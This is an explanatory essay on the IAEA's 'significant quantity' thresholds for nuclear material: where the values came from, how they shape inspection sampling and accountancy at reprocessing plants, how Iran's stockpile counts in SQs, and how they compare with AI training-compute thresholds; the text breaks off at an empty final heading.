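# The IAEA's Significant Quantities: A Safeguards Threshold Left Unrevised, and the Parallel with AI Compute Thresholds

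## What a significant quantity is

A significant quantity (SQ) is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around this unit. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. The IAEA adopted that value provisionally in 1977 and has never lowered it, though critics have long called it too high.

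The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. It was founded in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that it stays peaceful. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors count and measure nuclear material, compare their results with the operator's records, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. The first inspection under the IAEA's own system took place in 1962 at a research reactor in Norway (*IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements*, IAEA, 1983).

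At that time safeguards applied only to particular plants and shipments. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, greatly widened their scope. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons and must conclude an agreement with the IAEA that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards.

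That agreement is a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a rotating group of member states, drew up the model text, INFCIRC/153, soon after the treaty took effect. Such an agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material the state should have declared but did not. However, a state may withdraw material from safeguards for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine fuel. The IAEA's inspectors can detect and report cheating, but the agency has no power to stop it.

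Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 defines the technical objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons or other nuclear explosives, or "for purposes unknown". A second aim is to deter diversion by the risk of early detection. Including unknown purposes makes the inspectors' task much easier, because they do not have to show where missing material went.

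Paragraph 28 contains no numbers. Before anyone could plan an inspection, the IAEA had to decide how much material is significant, how soon detection must come to be timely, how probable detection must be, and how often it could tolerate a false alarm. Its answers are called the detection goals, and the SQ is the goal for quantity. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that nobody can deduce such figures from physics alone and that choosing them also involves policy.

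### The definition and the values

In its Safeguards Glossary, whose current edition dates from 2022, the IAEA defines an SQ as an approximate amount, the one at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The values now in use are these:

| Class | Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-use | Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
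| Direct-use | Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Direct-use | Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Indirect-use | Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Indirect-use | Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

The two classes reflect how much work it takes to turn the material into a weapon. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with about 0.7% uranium-235, an isotope that sustains a chain reaction much more readily. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the IAEA calls uranium with a share of 20% or more highly enriched uranium (HEU). Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and thorium turns into uranium-233 in a similar way.

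Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel counts as direct-use because a state would have to separate it chemically but would not have to produce it. Indirect-use material, such as low-enriched fuel for ordinary power reactors, still needs enrichment or irradiation. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium or HEU metal into finished weapon components would take seven to ten days, compared with three to twelve months for uranium enriched to below 20%. Both estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

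The plutonium value covers all isotopes of the element, though the IAEA excludes material that is mostly plutonium-238. The uranium values refer only to the uranium-235 content. One SQ of HEU is therefore about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at exactly 20%. Just below 20%, nearly identical material is no longer classed as HEU, so the larger value applies and one SQ becomes about 375 kg of uranium.

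The value is larger below the line because enrichment always leaves some uranium-235 behind in the waste stream, so a state that starts from low-enriched uranium needs more uranium-235 to begin with. The equivalents in tonnes are also round numbers. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than the official 75 kg. These are planning figures and are approximate, as the definition says.

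### Neither a critical mass nor a minimum

A critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction sustains itself. It depends on the material's shape and density and on what surrounds it, so a single isotope has many critical masses. An SQ refers to material that a state has removed from a civilian plant and must still convert and machine, and it includes an allowance for the losses at each step. The IAEA warns in its glossary against confusing an SQ with a critical mass.

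In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025), a short commentary, the nonproliferation specialist George Moore complains that writers often present the SQ as the least material from which anyone could build a bomb. The definition does not support that reading, because it describes an amount at which the IAEA cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb, without implying that the possibility can be excluded for smaller amounts. In 1983 the IAEA itself acknowledged that the sophisticated techniques of the nuclear-weapon states could significantly reduce the amount required, but it set those techniques aside as special cases. Moore also points out that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about its adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium.

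Moore also objects to a milder description, that an SQ is roughly the amount of material needed for one Nagasaki-like weapon. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, described it this way in an article, though Moore allowed that Lyman was probably simplifying. Moore's objection seems too strict. The SQs for direct-use material are the same weights as an older set of estimates, the "threshold amounts", which the IAEA presented in 1983 as the material needed for one explosive device, including manufacturing losses. Lyman's description is therefore a fair account of where the number came from, and it misleads only if a reader takes it to mean that a smaller amount is safe.

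The SQ concerns governments that might want a weapon. A guard force that protects plutonium against thieves may treat a much smaller amount as significant, if only because plutonium is highly toxic. The IAEA acknowledged in its booklet that the loss of one SQ could have serious political and military consequences in one non-nuclear-weapon state and much smaller ones in another, and would hardly matter in a country that already has an arsenal. It nevertheless uses the same values everywhere.

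### Iran's uranium in significant quantities

Diplomats and journalists also use the unit, and since 2025 they have used it mostly to discuss Iran. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran when the bombing began, so its last figures for the country's enriched uranium describe the stock on 13 June.

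The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board of Governors dated 4 June, puts the most highly enriched part of the stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Converting this amount into SQs takes three steps.

1. Establish what the weight refers to. Iran kept this material as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas, but the 440.9 kg is the weight of the uranium alone, without the fluorine.
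2. Find the uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains 440.9 × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of it.
3. Divide by the right value. Material at 60% is HEU, so one SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235, and 264.5 ÷ 25 comes to about 10.6 SQs.

This count has two small caveats. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the total, or about 10.4 SQs, and the IAEA estimated the rest partly from past operating records. Because "up to 60%" is a ceiling, the true number of SQs may be slightly lower.

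The same report lists 6,024.4 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%. If all of it were enriched to 5%, it would contain 301 kg of uranium-235, more than the 60% material does. But it is indirect-use material, for which one SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235, so the stock amounts to only about 4 SQs. A count in SQs therefore reflects both the amount of material and how close it is to weapon use, though only roughly, because there are just two classes.

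France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the "E3") did this arithmetic in public. The E3's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), a statement to the Board that November, correctly put the stock at "more than ten IAEA 'significant quantities'" of HEU. Newspapers tend to convert such figures into a number of weapons. The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani daily, reported that the material would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, and attributed the figure to IAEA calculations. This treats an amount with which the IAEA cannot exclude ten devices as enough to make ten. The condition about further enrichment is not part of the SQ either, since the IAEA classes uranium as direct-use material from 20% upwards. How many weapons Iran could really make would depend on its designs and its manufacturing losses, which the SQ does not specify.

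The IAEA pairs the SQ with a deadline, aiming to detect the diversion of one SQ of HEU within one month. Its February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), says the agency sent Tehran a reminder at the end of July 2025, when a check on Iran's declared HEU was already overdue. Iran had more than ten SQs of HEU.

Sixteen months after the reminder, the check has still not taken place. In September 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) repeated the IAEA's finding that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material, meaning its record of what exists and where has a gap. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), an account of a confidential IAEA report of 13 November, describes inspectors as still shut out of every bombed site. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go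 ahead while the United States threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The figure of 10.6 SQs therefore measures what Iran had in June 2025. The IAEA cannot tell how much of it is left or where it is, but this is not evidence that anyone has diverted it.

### Training compute and the shared question

Lawmakers have since adopted a similar kind of threshold for AI. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, above which a developer takes on legal duties. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for what the finished model can do, because ability is difficult to measure and a developer can count operations. But developers keep finding ways to reach a given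 level of ability with fewer operations, so a model just under the threshold can do more each year. Nuclear material stays the same, but the amount a bomb-maker needs and the number of states with the necessary skill can change. Both cases raise the question of what happens when a fixed number stands in for a danger that changes. There are nearly fifty years of experience with the SQ to help answer it, but only a few with compute thresholds.

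## How the values were set, 1967 to 1977

The 8 kg figure for plutonium is ten years older than the SQ. In December 1966 the UN General Assembly asked Secretary-General U Thant to report on the effects of nuclear weapons, and on what acquiring them would mean for a state's economy and security. He appointed twelve experts, four of them from nuclear-weapon states. The United Nations published their unanimous report, document A/6858 of 6 October 1967, as *Effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons* (1968).

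### The 1967 figures

The quantities come from the part of the report on costs. To work out the price of a small arsenal, the experts estimated that one warhead would need "some eight kilogrammes" of plutonium containing 95% plutonium-239, or about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90–95%. Either amount would produce a yield of around 20 kilotons. The report gives about the same yield for the bombs of 1945, which supports Lyman's description of an SQ as enough for a Nagasaki-like weapon.

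An annex credits both figures to a Swedish study made for the report but does not show the calculation behind them. The head of Sweden's defence research institute was one of the twelve experts.

The experts then multiplied the 8 kg by the number of warheads. A state that built one warhead a year for ten years would need 80 kg of plutonium, which would cost about $70 million at roughly $0.9 million per kilogram. Design, testing and storage brought the programme's total cost to $104 million. At ten warheads a year, the cost per warhead fell from about $11 million to $1.9 million.

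For this purpose the figure did not need to be exact. The experts also estimated the cost of a modest nuclear force with 100 warheads. The warheads accounted for only about $200 million of a total of at least $1,700 million, and most of the rest was for missiles and bombers. An error of a kilogram or two per warhead would hardly have changed the estimate.

The experts wrote that military secrecy severely restricted what anyone had published about assembling warheads, and that on costs "no estimates can be better than illustrative". They were estimating the cost of "a first generation of simple nuclear warheads", with a yield fixed at 20 kilotons, and did not ask how little plutonium would produce a nuclear explosion of any size.

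### From threshold amounts to significant quantities

The IAEA turned these figures into its threshold amounts, the estimates of what one device requires. The evidence for the link is a footnote in its 1983 booklet, which cites A/6858 as the source. The SQs for direct-use material then took over the same weights, with some changes to what the weights refer to:

| Material | UN report, 1967 | Threshold amount | Significant quantity |
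|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | About 8 kg, 95% plutonium-239 | 8 kg, more than 95% plutonium-239 | 8 kg of plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-238 |
| Uranium | About 25 kg, enriched to 90–95% | 25 kg, enriched to more than 90–95% | 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more |
| Uranium-233 | No figure | 8 kg | 8 kg |

The footnote cannot explain the uranium-233 value in the last row. The UN experts left uranium-233 out of their cost estimates because it was rare and, as far as they knew, nobody had used it in an explosive. The IAEA names no other source for the value.

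It is unclear how the threshold amounts allow for manufacturing losses. The UN experts did not mention an allowance when they gave their figures, though they may have meant to include one. The Nagasaki bomb produced about 20 kilotons from 6.1 kg of plutonium, according to Cochran and Paine's *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995), a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. A state that started with 8 kg could lose 1.9 kg, nearly a quarter, and still have enough for the same bomb. This rough comparison makes an allowance for losses plausible, but the IAEA's booklet does not give its size.

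Weapons-grade plutonium comes from fuel that has spent only a short time in a reactor. Fuel in a power station stays in much longer, so its plutonium contains more of the isotopes that weapon designers try to avoid. The IAEA set the SQ at 8 kg for plutonium of almost any composition, and so applied a figure for weapons-grade material to the plutonium that civilian plants handle.

For uranium, the IAEA switched from the weight of the metal to the weight of the uranium-235 in it. The UN's estimate was 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90–95%, which contains 22.5 to 23.8 kg of uranium-235. One SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 26 to 28 kg of uranium at the same enrichment, so it is slightly higher than the estimate it came from.

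The value for low-enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235, is harder to trace. Losses in enrichment explain only part of the difference between this value and the 25 kg set for HEU. The enrichment plants in the UN report recovered about 4.5 grams of uranium-235 from each kilogram of natural uranium. At that rate, one SQ of natural uranium, 10 tonnes, would yield 45 kg of uranium-235, almost enough for two SQs of HEU.

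Near 20% enrichment, the losses account for almost none of the difference between the SQs for low-enriched uranium and HEU. Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) calculates that 375 kg of uranium at 20%, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, could be further enriched to produce 79 to 80 kg of uranium at 93.5%, or about three SQs of HEU. The IAEA's 1983 definition took account of "any conversion process involved", but the booklet does not explain how this led to 75 kg.

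### Whose bomb, and how large

All these values assume a state building its first bomb. Thomas Shea of the IAEA wrote in 1992, in a passage that Cochran and Paine quote, that the SQs concern the acquisition of "a first nuclear explosive by a non-nuclear weapon state". Such a state would have no test results to work from and would presumably choose a cautious design. The IAEA could therefore set aside, as "special cases", the smaller amounts that the nuclear-weapon states needed. This argument depends on those states keeping their lead in technique, an assumption that critics later attacked.

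The footnote about special cases deals only with skill, not yield. The UN experts had estimated the material needed for a 20-kiloton warhead, whereas the definition of an SQ contains no minimum yield. At some point between 1967 and 1977, the experts' figure came to be used, unchanged, for explosives of any yield.

### SAGSI and the four parameters

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of experts that advises the IAEA's Director General, recommended the SQs. Its American member, Carl Bennett, described the group's origins to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in December 1977. The NRC's transcript is titled *Briefing by Carl Bennett on Forthcoming Meeting of Standing Advisory Group* (1977).

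According to Bennett, the group was a Japanese idea and nearly a condition of Japan's joining the NPT. R. Imai, a Japanese writer on safeguards, had pointed out around 1973 that INFCIRC/153 left room for a committee of experts to interpret its technical terms. Bennett said that phrases such as "significant quantities" had "no quantitative meaning". Japan also wanted to be sure that its treatment was "not one whit different than anybody else's". A single set of numbers for every country suited that wish, whether or not the numbers reflected what each country could build.

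SAGSI first met in December 1975, and Japan ratified the treaty the next year. The group's ten original members served as individuals, with their governments' consent, and met in private for a week at a time. But the US government paid Bennett's salary, and he met regularly with officials from several agencies to learn the American position, though he did not consider himself bound by it. According to another NRC document, officials drafted a cable with US views on safeguards criteria for one of SAGSI's September meetings but failed to send it in time.

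The IAEA's Secretariat, the staff under the Director General, was having considerable trouble deciding what inspectors should aim to detect, and it wanted SAGSI to begin with the numbers. Many of SAGSI's members felt that nothing would improve until the IAEA had to account for its inspections, so in mid-1976 SAGSI started instead by designing an annual report on how safeguards were working.

SAGSI then identified four parameters that needed values: significant quantity, detection time, detection probability and false-alarm probability. The first three correspond to the phrases "significant quantities", "timely detection" and "risk of early detection" in paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 does not mention false alarms, but somebody still has to decide how many are acceptable. Every measurement has some error, so inspectors who react to smaller discrepancies will accuse innocent operators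 more often.

In 1977 SAGSI sent its recommended values to the IAEA's director of safeguards. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such, according to Cochran. He also says the group had considered the problem for several years, but it had existed for only about two years.

SAGSI does not seem to have made a new estimate of how much nuclear material a bomb requires. Bruno Pellaud, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote to Cochran and Paine in September 1994 that the SQs came from analyses "first carried out more than 25 years ago", which means 1969 at the latest, long before SAGSI's first meeting. The members' discussion of the 8 kg is not public, including whether anyone objected. The version of Bennett's briefing that the NRC released in 1980 leaves out pages 15 to 41, the rest of the document.

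### How the values reached the Board

The values reached the Board of Governors through the annual report that SAGSI had helped to design. The first edition, issued in 1977, covered inspections in 1976. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, a history by the safeguards specialists Bytchkov and Carlson, reprints that edition's main finding that there had not been "any diversion of a significant quantity" of safeguarded material in any of the 41 states inspected. The Secretariat did not present the detection goals, including the values now in use, to the Board until the next edition, which covered 1977 and came out in 1978.

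In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA conceded that physics alone could not settle these values and wrote that it had set them "on a provisional basis". The goals were "not rigid requirements" and would serve as guidelines for setting the targets of actual inspections. The IAEA added that at some large plants those targets could not be as strict as a single SQ.

The "provisional" values had no end date. The IAEA said it would use them until it developed new goals that would make safeguards more effective and efficient. That condition concerns how well inspections work, so it does not oblige anyone to revise the 8 kg value on learning that a bomb needs less.

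### Who can change the numbers

No state has signed an agreement that contains the figure of 8 kg. The figure is not in the NPT or INFCIRC/153. Bytchkov and Carlson point out that the safeguards agreements the IAEA concludes on the INFCIRC/153 model all state the objective in identical words. The IAEA turned this wording into the working aim of detecting the loss of one SQ from a plant. The values appear in the IAEA's own papers, such as the Safeguards Glossary.

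The IAEA could therefore lower the SQ without amending the treaty or renegotiating any agreement. A government that disliked the new value could complain about the cost or the burden on its industry, but it could not claim that its agreement guaranteed the old one. There may be lesser legal complications. Pellaud wrote in his letter that the IAEA was studying the "technical, legal and cost implications" of changing such parameters, but he did not specify the legal ones.

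It is less clear who inside the IAEA would have to make the decision. SAGSI can only advise. Japan wanted the group to answer to the Board, but the Director General resisted, and it answers to him. The group's job still includes keeping the numbers up to date. According to *SAGSI* by John Carlson, who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, its terms of reference include advising on the objectives and parameters of safeguards so that these remain valid as technical, legal and political circumstances change.

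The Board cannot easily follow this work. SAGSI's reports are confidential, and the Secretariat has a long-standing policy of not showing them to the Board or to member states. The Board received regular outlines of the group's agenda until 1989. Carlson regretted that so little of the work was visible, but he thought it might be best to keep the reports secret because the Board had become so politicised.

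In 1994, two IAEA officials gave different accounts of who sets the values. In August the agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the estimates were too high and that the IAEA had known this for some time. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." In a letter of 13 September, which Cochran and Paine reprint along with the newspaper article, Pellaud wrote that there had been repeated reviews and that each time "the Agency" had concluded that there was not enough reason for a change.

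Pellaud's version fits the documents better. SAGSI recommended the values, the Secretariat adopted them, and the 1983 booklet states that they were "presented to" the Board, not that the Board approved them. Kyd may have been describing the politics. He told the newspaper that member states preferred the higher values partly because lower ones would mean more inspections, which they would have to pay for. So the Secretariat probably has the formal authority to revise the SQs on SAGSI's advice. It is uncertain whether a Director General could do so against the Board's wishes, and none of these accounts describes an attempt.

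## How the value determines inspection work

How much the SQ affects an inspector's work depends on the form of the material. A reactor or a store holds separate items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed cans of plutonium oxide, which inspectors can count and test. A bulk-handling plant processes nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, so inspectors must rely on imperfect measurements. A smaller SQ means more tests at a store, but at a large bulk-handling plant it requires more precise measurements than anyone has achieved.

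### Sampling items

Inspectors' counts of fuel assemblies are already stricter than the SQ requires. The IAEA explained in 1983 that these counts aim to detect a single missing assembly. An assembly in a typical research reactor contains at most 400 g of HEU, and one from an ordinary power reactor contains no more than half an SQ of plutonium. Lowering the plutonium SQ to 4 kg would therefore not add any counting work.

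But a state could replace some items with dummies, which a count would not reveal. Inspectors therefore pick items at random and measure them. Suppose that a store holds N items with x kg of plutonium in each, and that the inspectors want to detect the loss of a goal quantity of M kg. To remove that much, the state has to empty M/x items. If the inspectors test n of the N items, each dummy has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the test, and the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^(M/x). Setting this equal to β, the largest acceptable chance of missing the diversion, gives the sample size:

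n = N(1 − β^(x/M))

Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and β is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of detection. If inspectors aim to detect the diversion of 8 kg, which would require the state to empty eight cans, they need to test about 25 cans. They need to test 44 for a goal of 4 kg and 90 for a goal of 1 kg.

The formula assumes that a test always detects a dummy and never mistakes a good can for one. The IAEA's own sample sizes also depend on measurement accuracy and the acceptable rate of false alarms. But according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, a paper on the agency's statistical methods, the IAEA's formula has the same basis. It approximates the chance of picking at least one falsified item when there are enough of them to add up to an SQ. The paper compares this approximation with an exact calculation and finds that,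 in every case relevant to safeguards, the approximate sample size is at most three items too large.

Halving the goal multiplies the sample by 1 + β^(x/M), where M is the old goal. This factor is always less than 2. In the example it is 1.75. If the same 100 kg were in 1,000 cans of 100 g, the sample would nearly double, from about 28 cans to 56. The increase is smaller with large items because the inspectors already have to test most of them.

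A state could also take a little from every can instead of emptying a few. Only an accurate measurement would reveal that, and measurement accuracy becomes the main problem at a bulk-handling plant.

### Material unaccounted for

The operator of a bulk-handling plant keeps accounts of its plutonium. The amount there at the start of a period, plus what arrives, minus what leaves, should equal the amount there at the end. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the amount in the accounts and the amount measured. It is rarely zero, even when no plutonium has been diverted, because powder sticks to equipment, some plutonium goes out with the waste, and the instruments are imperfect.

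The IAEA checks the operator's figures by measuring some of the same material itself. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (2016), a paper from the IAEA's safeguards staff, describes these paired measurements as the data for verifying a plant's MUF. The pairs also show how large measurement errors usually are. The IAEA had collected more than 50,000 pairs by 1995, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress.

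The typical size of the error in MUF is its standard deviation, σ. The Office of Technology Assessment explains how inspectors can use it to set an alarm:

1. If nothing is missing, the measured MUF scatters around zero. It exceeds 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so an alarm at that level gives 5% false alarms.
2. If a quantity L is missing, the measured MUF scatters around L instead.
3. For the alarm to go off 95% of the time, L has to lie another 1.645σ above the alarm level. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95% probability is therefore 3.29σ.

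The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90–95%, and at 90% the smallest detectable loss falls to 2.93σ. A loss of 2σ would still trigger the alarm 64% of the time, and a loss of 1σ would do so 26% of the time. The IAEA said in 1983 that it used the 5% false-alarm rate only to plan its samples, and that the real rate was far lower because inspectors followed up each anomaly to look for an innocent cause.

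Inspectors can also work backwards from the loss they want to detect to the amount of plutonium a plant can handle. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, σ must be no more than 8 ÷ 3.29 = 2.43 kg. If σ is 1% of the plutonium that passes through the plant, the plant can handle at most 243 kg in each accounting period. The table repeats the calculation for 4 kg, the US Department of Energy's figure, and for 1 kg, which is close to what the SQ's harshest critics propose. The last column assumes that spent fuel is 0.8% plutonium.

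| Goal | Cans to test out of 100 | Largest tolerable σ | Plutonium per accounting period at 1% error | Equivalent in spent fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 25 | 2.43 kg | 243 kg | 30 tonnes |
| 4 kg | 44 | 1.22 kg | 122 kg | 15 tonnes |
| 1 kg | 90 | 0.30 kg | 30 kg | 4 tonnes |

The 1% figure is realistic for a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. The IAEA expected this uncertainty for such plants in 1990 and still did in 2001, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). Applying it to throughput alone is a simplification, because measuring the material still inside the plant adds some error.

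Enrichment plants are easier to inspect because operators can weigh a 2.5-tonne cylinder of uranium hexafluoride to within half a kilogram, and a centrifuge plant holds little material in its machines at any moment. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that existing methods could safeguard even very large centrifuge plants, provided inspectors could detect any attempt to rearrange the machines to make HEU.

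### Why large reprocessing plants miss the goal

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this arithmetic to Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant that Japan was planning for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, published his paper. According to Lyman, Miller calculated that with an error of 1% and one full inventory a year, the smallest loss detectable with 95% probability would be 246 kg of plutonium, which is more than 30 SQs.

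Others have produced slightly different numbers for a plant of this size, mainly because they assume different amounts of plutonium in the fuel. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed 0.8%, or 6,400 kg of plutonium a year, which gave a σ of 64 kg and a smallest detectable loss of 211 kg, about 26 SQs. In 2009 Shirley Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's Rokkasho safeguards project, assumed 1% and gave an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten SQs. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) quotes her figure. The 80 kg appears to be a single σ, so it has to be multiplied by 3.29 before it can be compared with Miller's estimate. That gives 263 kg, or about 33 SQs.

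The annual balance at such a plant can barely detect the loss of a single SQ. With a σ of 64 kg and the usual alarm level, a loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. Meeting the 8 kg goal would require an overall error of about 0.04%, and a 4 kg goal would require 0.02%. The best laboratory methods that the Office of Technology Assessment listed had target errors of 0.1% or more for a single type of measurement. Lowering the SQ to 4 kg would therefore not improve the accountancy at Rokkasho, and its shortfall, counted in SQs, would roughly double.

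The IAEA used to allow for this openly. Until about 1990 it judged reprocessing plants against an "accountancy verification goal", which was the larger of 8 kg and 3.3% of the year's plutonium throughput. The two were equal at about 30 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Above that size the goal depended on the plant's throughput, not the SQ, so lowering the SQ would not have changed it.

The IAEA's revised criteria of 1991 no longer mentioned this goal. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the change to better measurements and practices. Lyman suggested that the change could also be a way to conceal how poor conventional accountancy was. There is no evidence of that motive, but better measurements cannot be the whole explanation, since the expected error at reprocessing plants was still 1% ten years later. After 1991 the IAEA had a single official goal, which its accountancy could not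 meet at the largest plants.

Public information about Rokkasho suggests that the gap remains. Johnson said in 2006 that the system could not come close to detecting a loss of 1 SQ, even if its overall error were 0.7–0.8%. On her figure of 8,000 kg a year, an error of 0.7% would make the smallest detectable loss about 184 kg. Kuperman and colleagues add that one of the plant's automatic systems for measuring plutonium had an error of 6%, and that the IAEA shares an on-site laboratory with the operator, which creates an opportunity for tampering. The plant had not begun commercial operation when they wrote. Independent assessment is difficult because the IAEA keeps the details of its statistical tests at particular plants confidential, even from its own Board.

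### Shorter accounting periods

One remedy is to draw up the balance more often. A plant that processes 6,400 kg a year processes about 530 kg a month. A 1% error in the monthly balance is 5.3 kg, which makes the smallest detectable loss about 18 kg. With a weekly balance, it would be about 4 kg. Miller found that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden removal of one SQ from a large plant.

However, a proper inventory means stopping the plant and cleaning out its equipment, which takes about a week. In 1983, the IAEA put the practical limit at four such inventories a year and said most operators were reluctant to do more than one or two.

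Operators and inspectors have therefore turned to near-real-time accountancy, in which they use instruments in a running plant's tanks and pipes to estimate the plutonium inside every few days. Some specialists hoped this would reduce the detectable loss at a large plant to 8 kg. However, of two mid-1980s studies cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, one gave detection limits of 17 kg for a sudden diversion and 24 kg for a gradual one, and the other found uncertainties of 15 to 30 kg. Either result would be much better than 211 kg but would still miss the current goal.

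Experience at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) in England was worse. An analysis of its design had predicted a σ of 6.7 kg for the annual balance, which implies a smallest detectable loss of 22 kg. In 2001 the operator and European inspectors described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. A pipe later leaked about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium, nearly 24 SQs, onto the floor of a sealed cell. Lyman reports that nobody noticed the discrepancy for eight months, and that finding the leak took another month. The plutonium never left the plant, and the operator's own safeguards staff were the first to notice a problem, while several safety instruments were malfunctioning. The European inspectors, whose standard was to detect the loss of one SQ within a month, had apparently not raised the alarm.

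Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how small errors add up. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the spent fuel should have contained. The shortfall was about 25 SQs, but less than 3% of the total. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to discarded fuel cladding, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. At a nearby plant that made plutonium fuel, about 69 kg of plutonium was stuck in the equipment by 1994. The instruments for measuring this residue had an error of about 15%, or more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of an SQ until the operator took the equipment apart.

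No one has shown that any of this plutonium went into a weapon. Besides accountancy, the IAEA uses cameras, seals and knowledge of a plant's design, which make many kinds of diversion harder. At the start of the reprocessing line, where a litre of solution contains about 2 g of plutonium, a state would have to remove some 4,000 litres to obtain 8 kg. But the IAEA has no satisfactory way to quantify this extra protection, so it cannot show that the protection makes up for the lack of precision in accountancy.

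Specialists also disagree about how much failing to detect one SQ matters. Some told the Office of Technology Assessment that safeguards at a plant like Rokkasho mainly need to detect a large weapons programme, and that they can do this. They added that Japan would hardly risk its reputation for a few kilograms. Others replied that even a very small arsenal could have great political and military effects, and that the IAEA has to treat all states alike, so it could not easily demand more of a less trusted country that built a similar plant. The second argument seems stronger here, because the IAEA's goal is one SQ everywhere.

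### Accepting more false alarms

Inspectors can detect smaller losses with the same instruments if they lower the alarm level. In an Office of Technology Assessment example, a plant's loss has to reach 16 kg for inspectors to detect it with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate. The alarm level is 8 kg, so the loss of one SQ (8 kg) would go unnoticed half the time. Lowering the alarm level from 8 kg (1.645σ) to 4 kg (0.823σ) raises the chance of detecting that loss to 79%, but it also raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 21%.

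Whether a 21% chance of a false alarm at each balance is tolerable depends on how often the plant draws one up. A yearly balance would produce a false alarm about every five years, while a monthly one would produce two or three a year, each of which inspectors have to investigate. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that inspectors who became used to false alarms might stop taking alarms seriously, which could leave detection worse than before. Kuperman and colleagues worry that operators might also ignore the alarms, or even switch the system off. Lyman argued in 2005 that people had learned to accept more false alarms at airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and should accept more at plutonium plants too.

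Lyman's argument has some force at medium-sized plants but does not help at the largest ones. With a σ of 64 kg, halving the alarm level would raise the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss to only about 24%, and 21% of balances would trigger an alarm even with nothing missing. A lower SQ would also cancel much of the benefit at other plants. If the plant in the example had a goal of 4 kg, its inspectors would have to accept false alarms about a third of the time to detect a 4 kg loss about two thirds of the time.

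### Conversion times and deadlines

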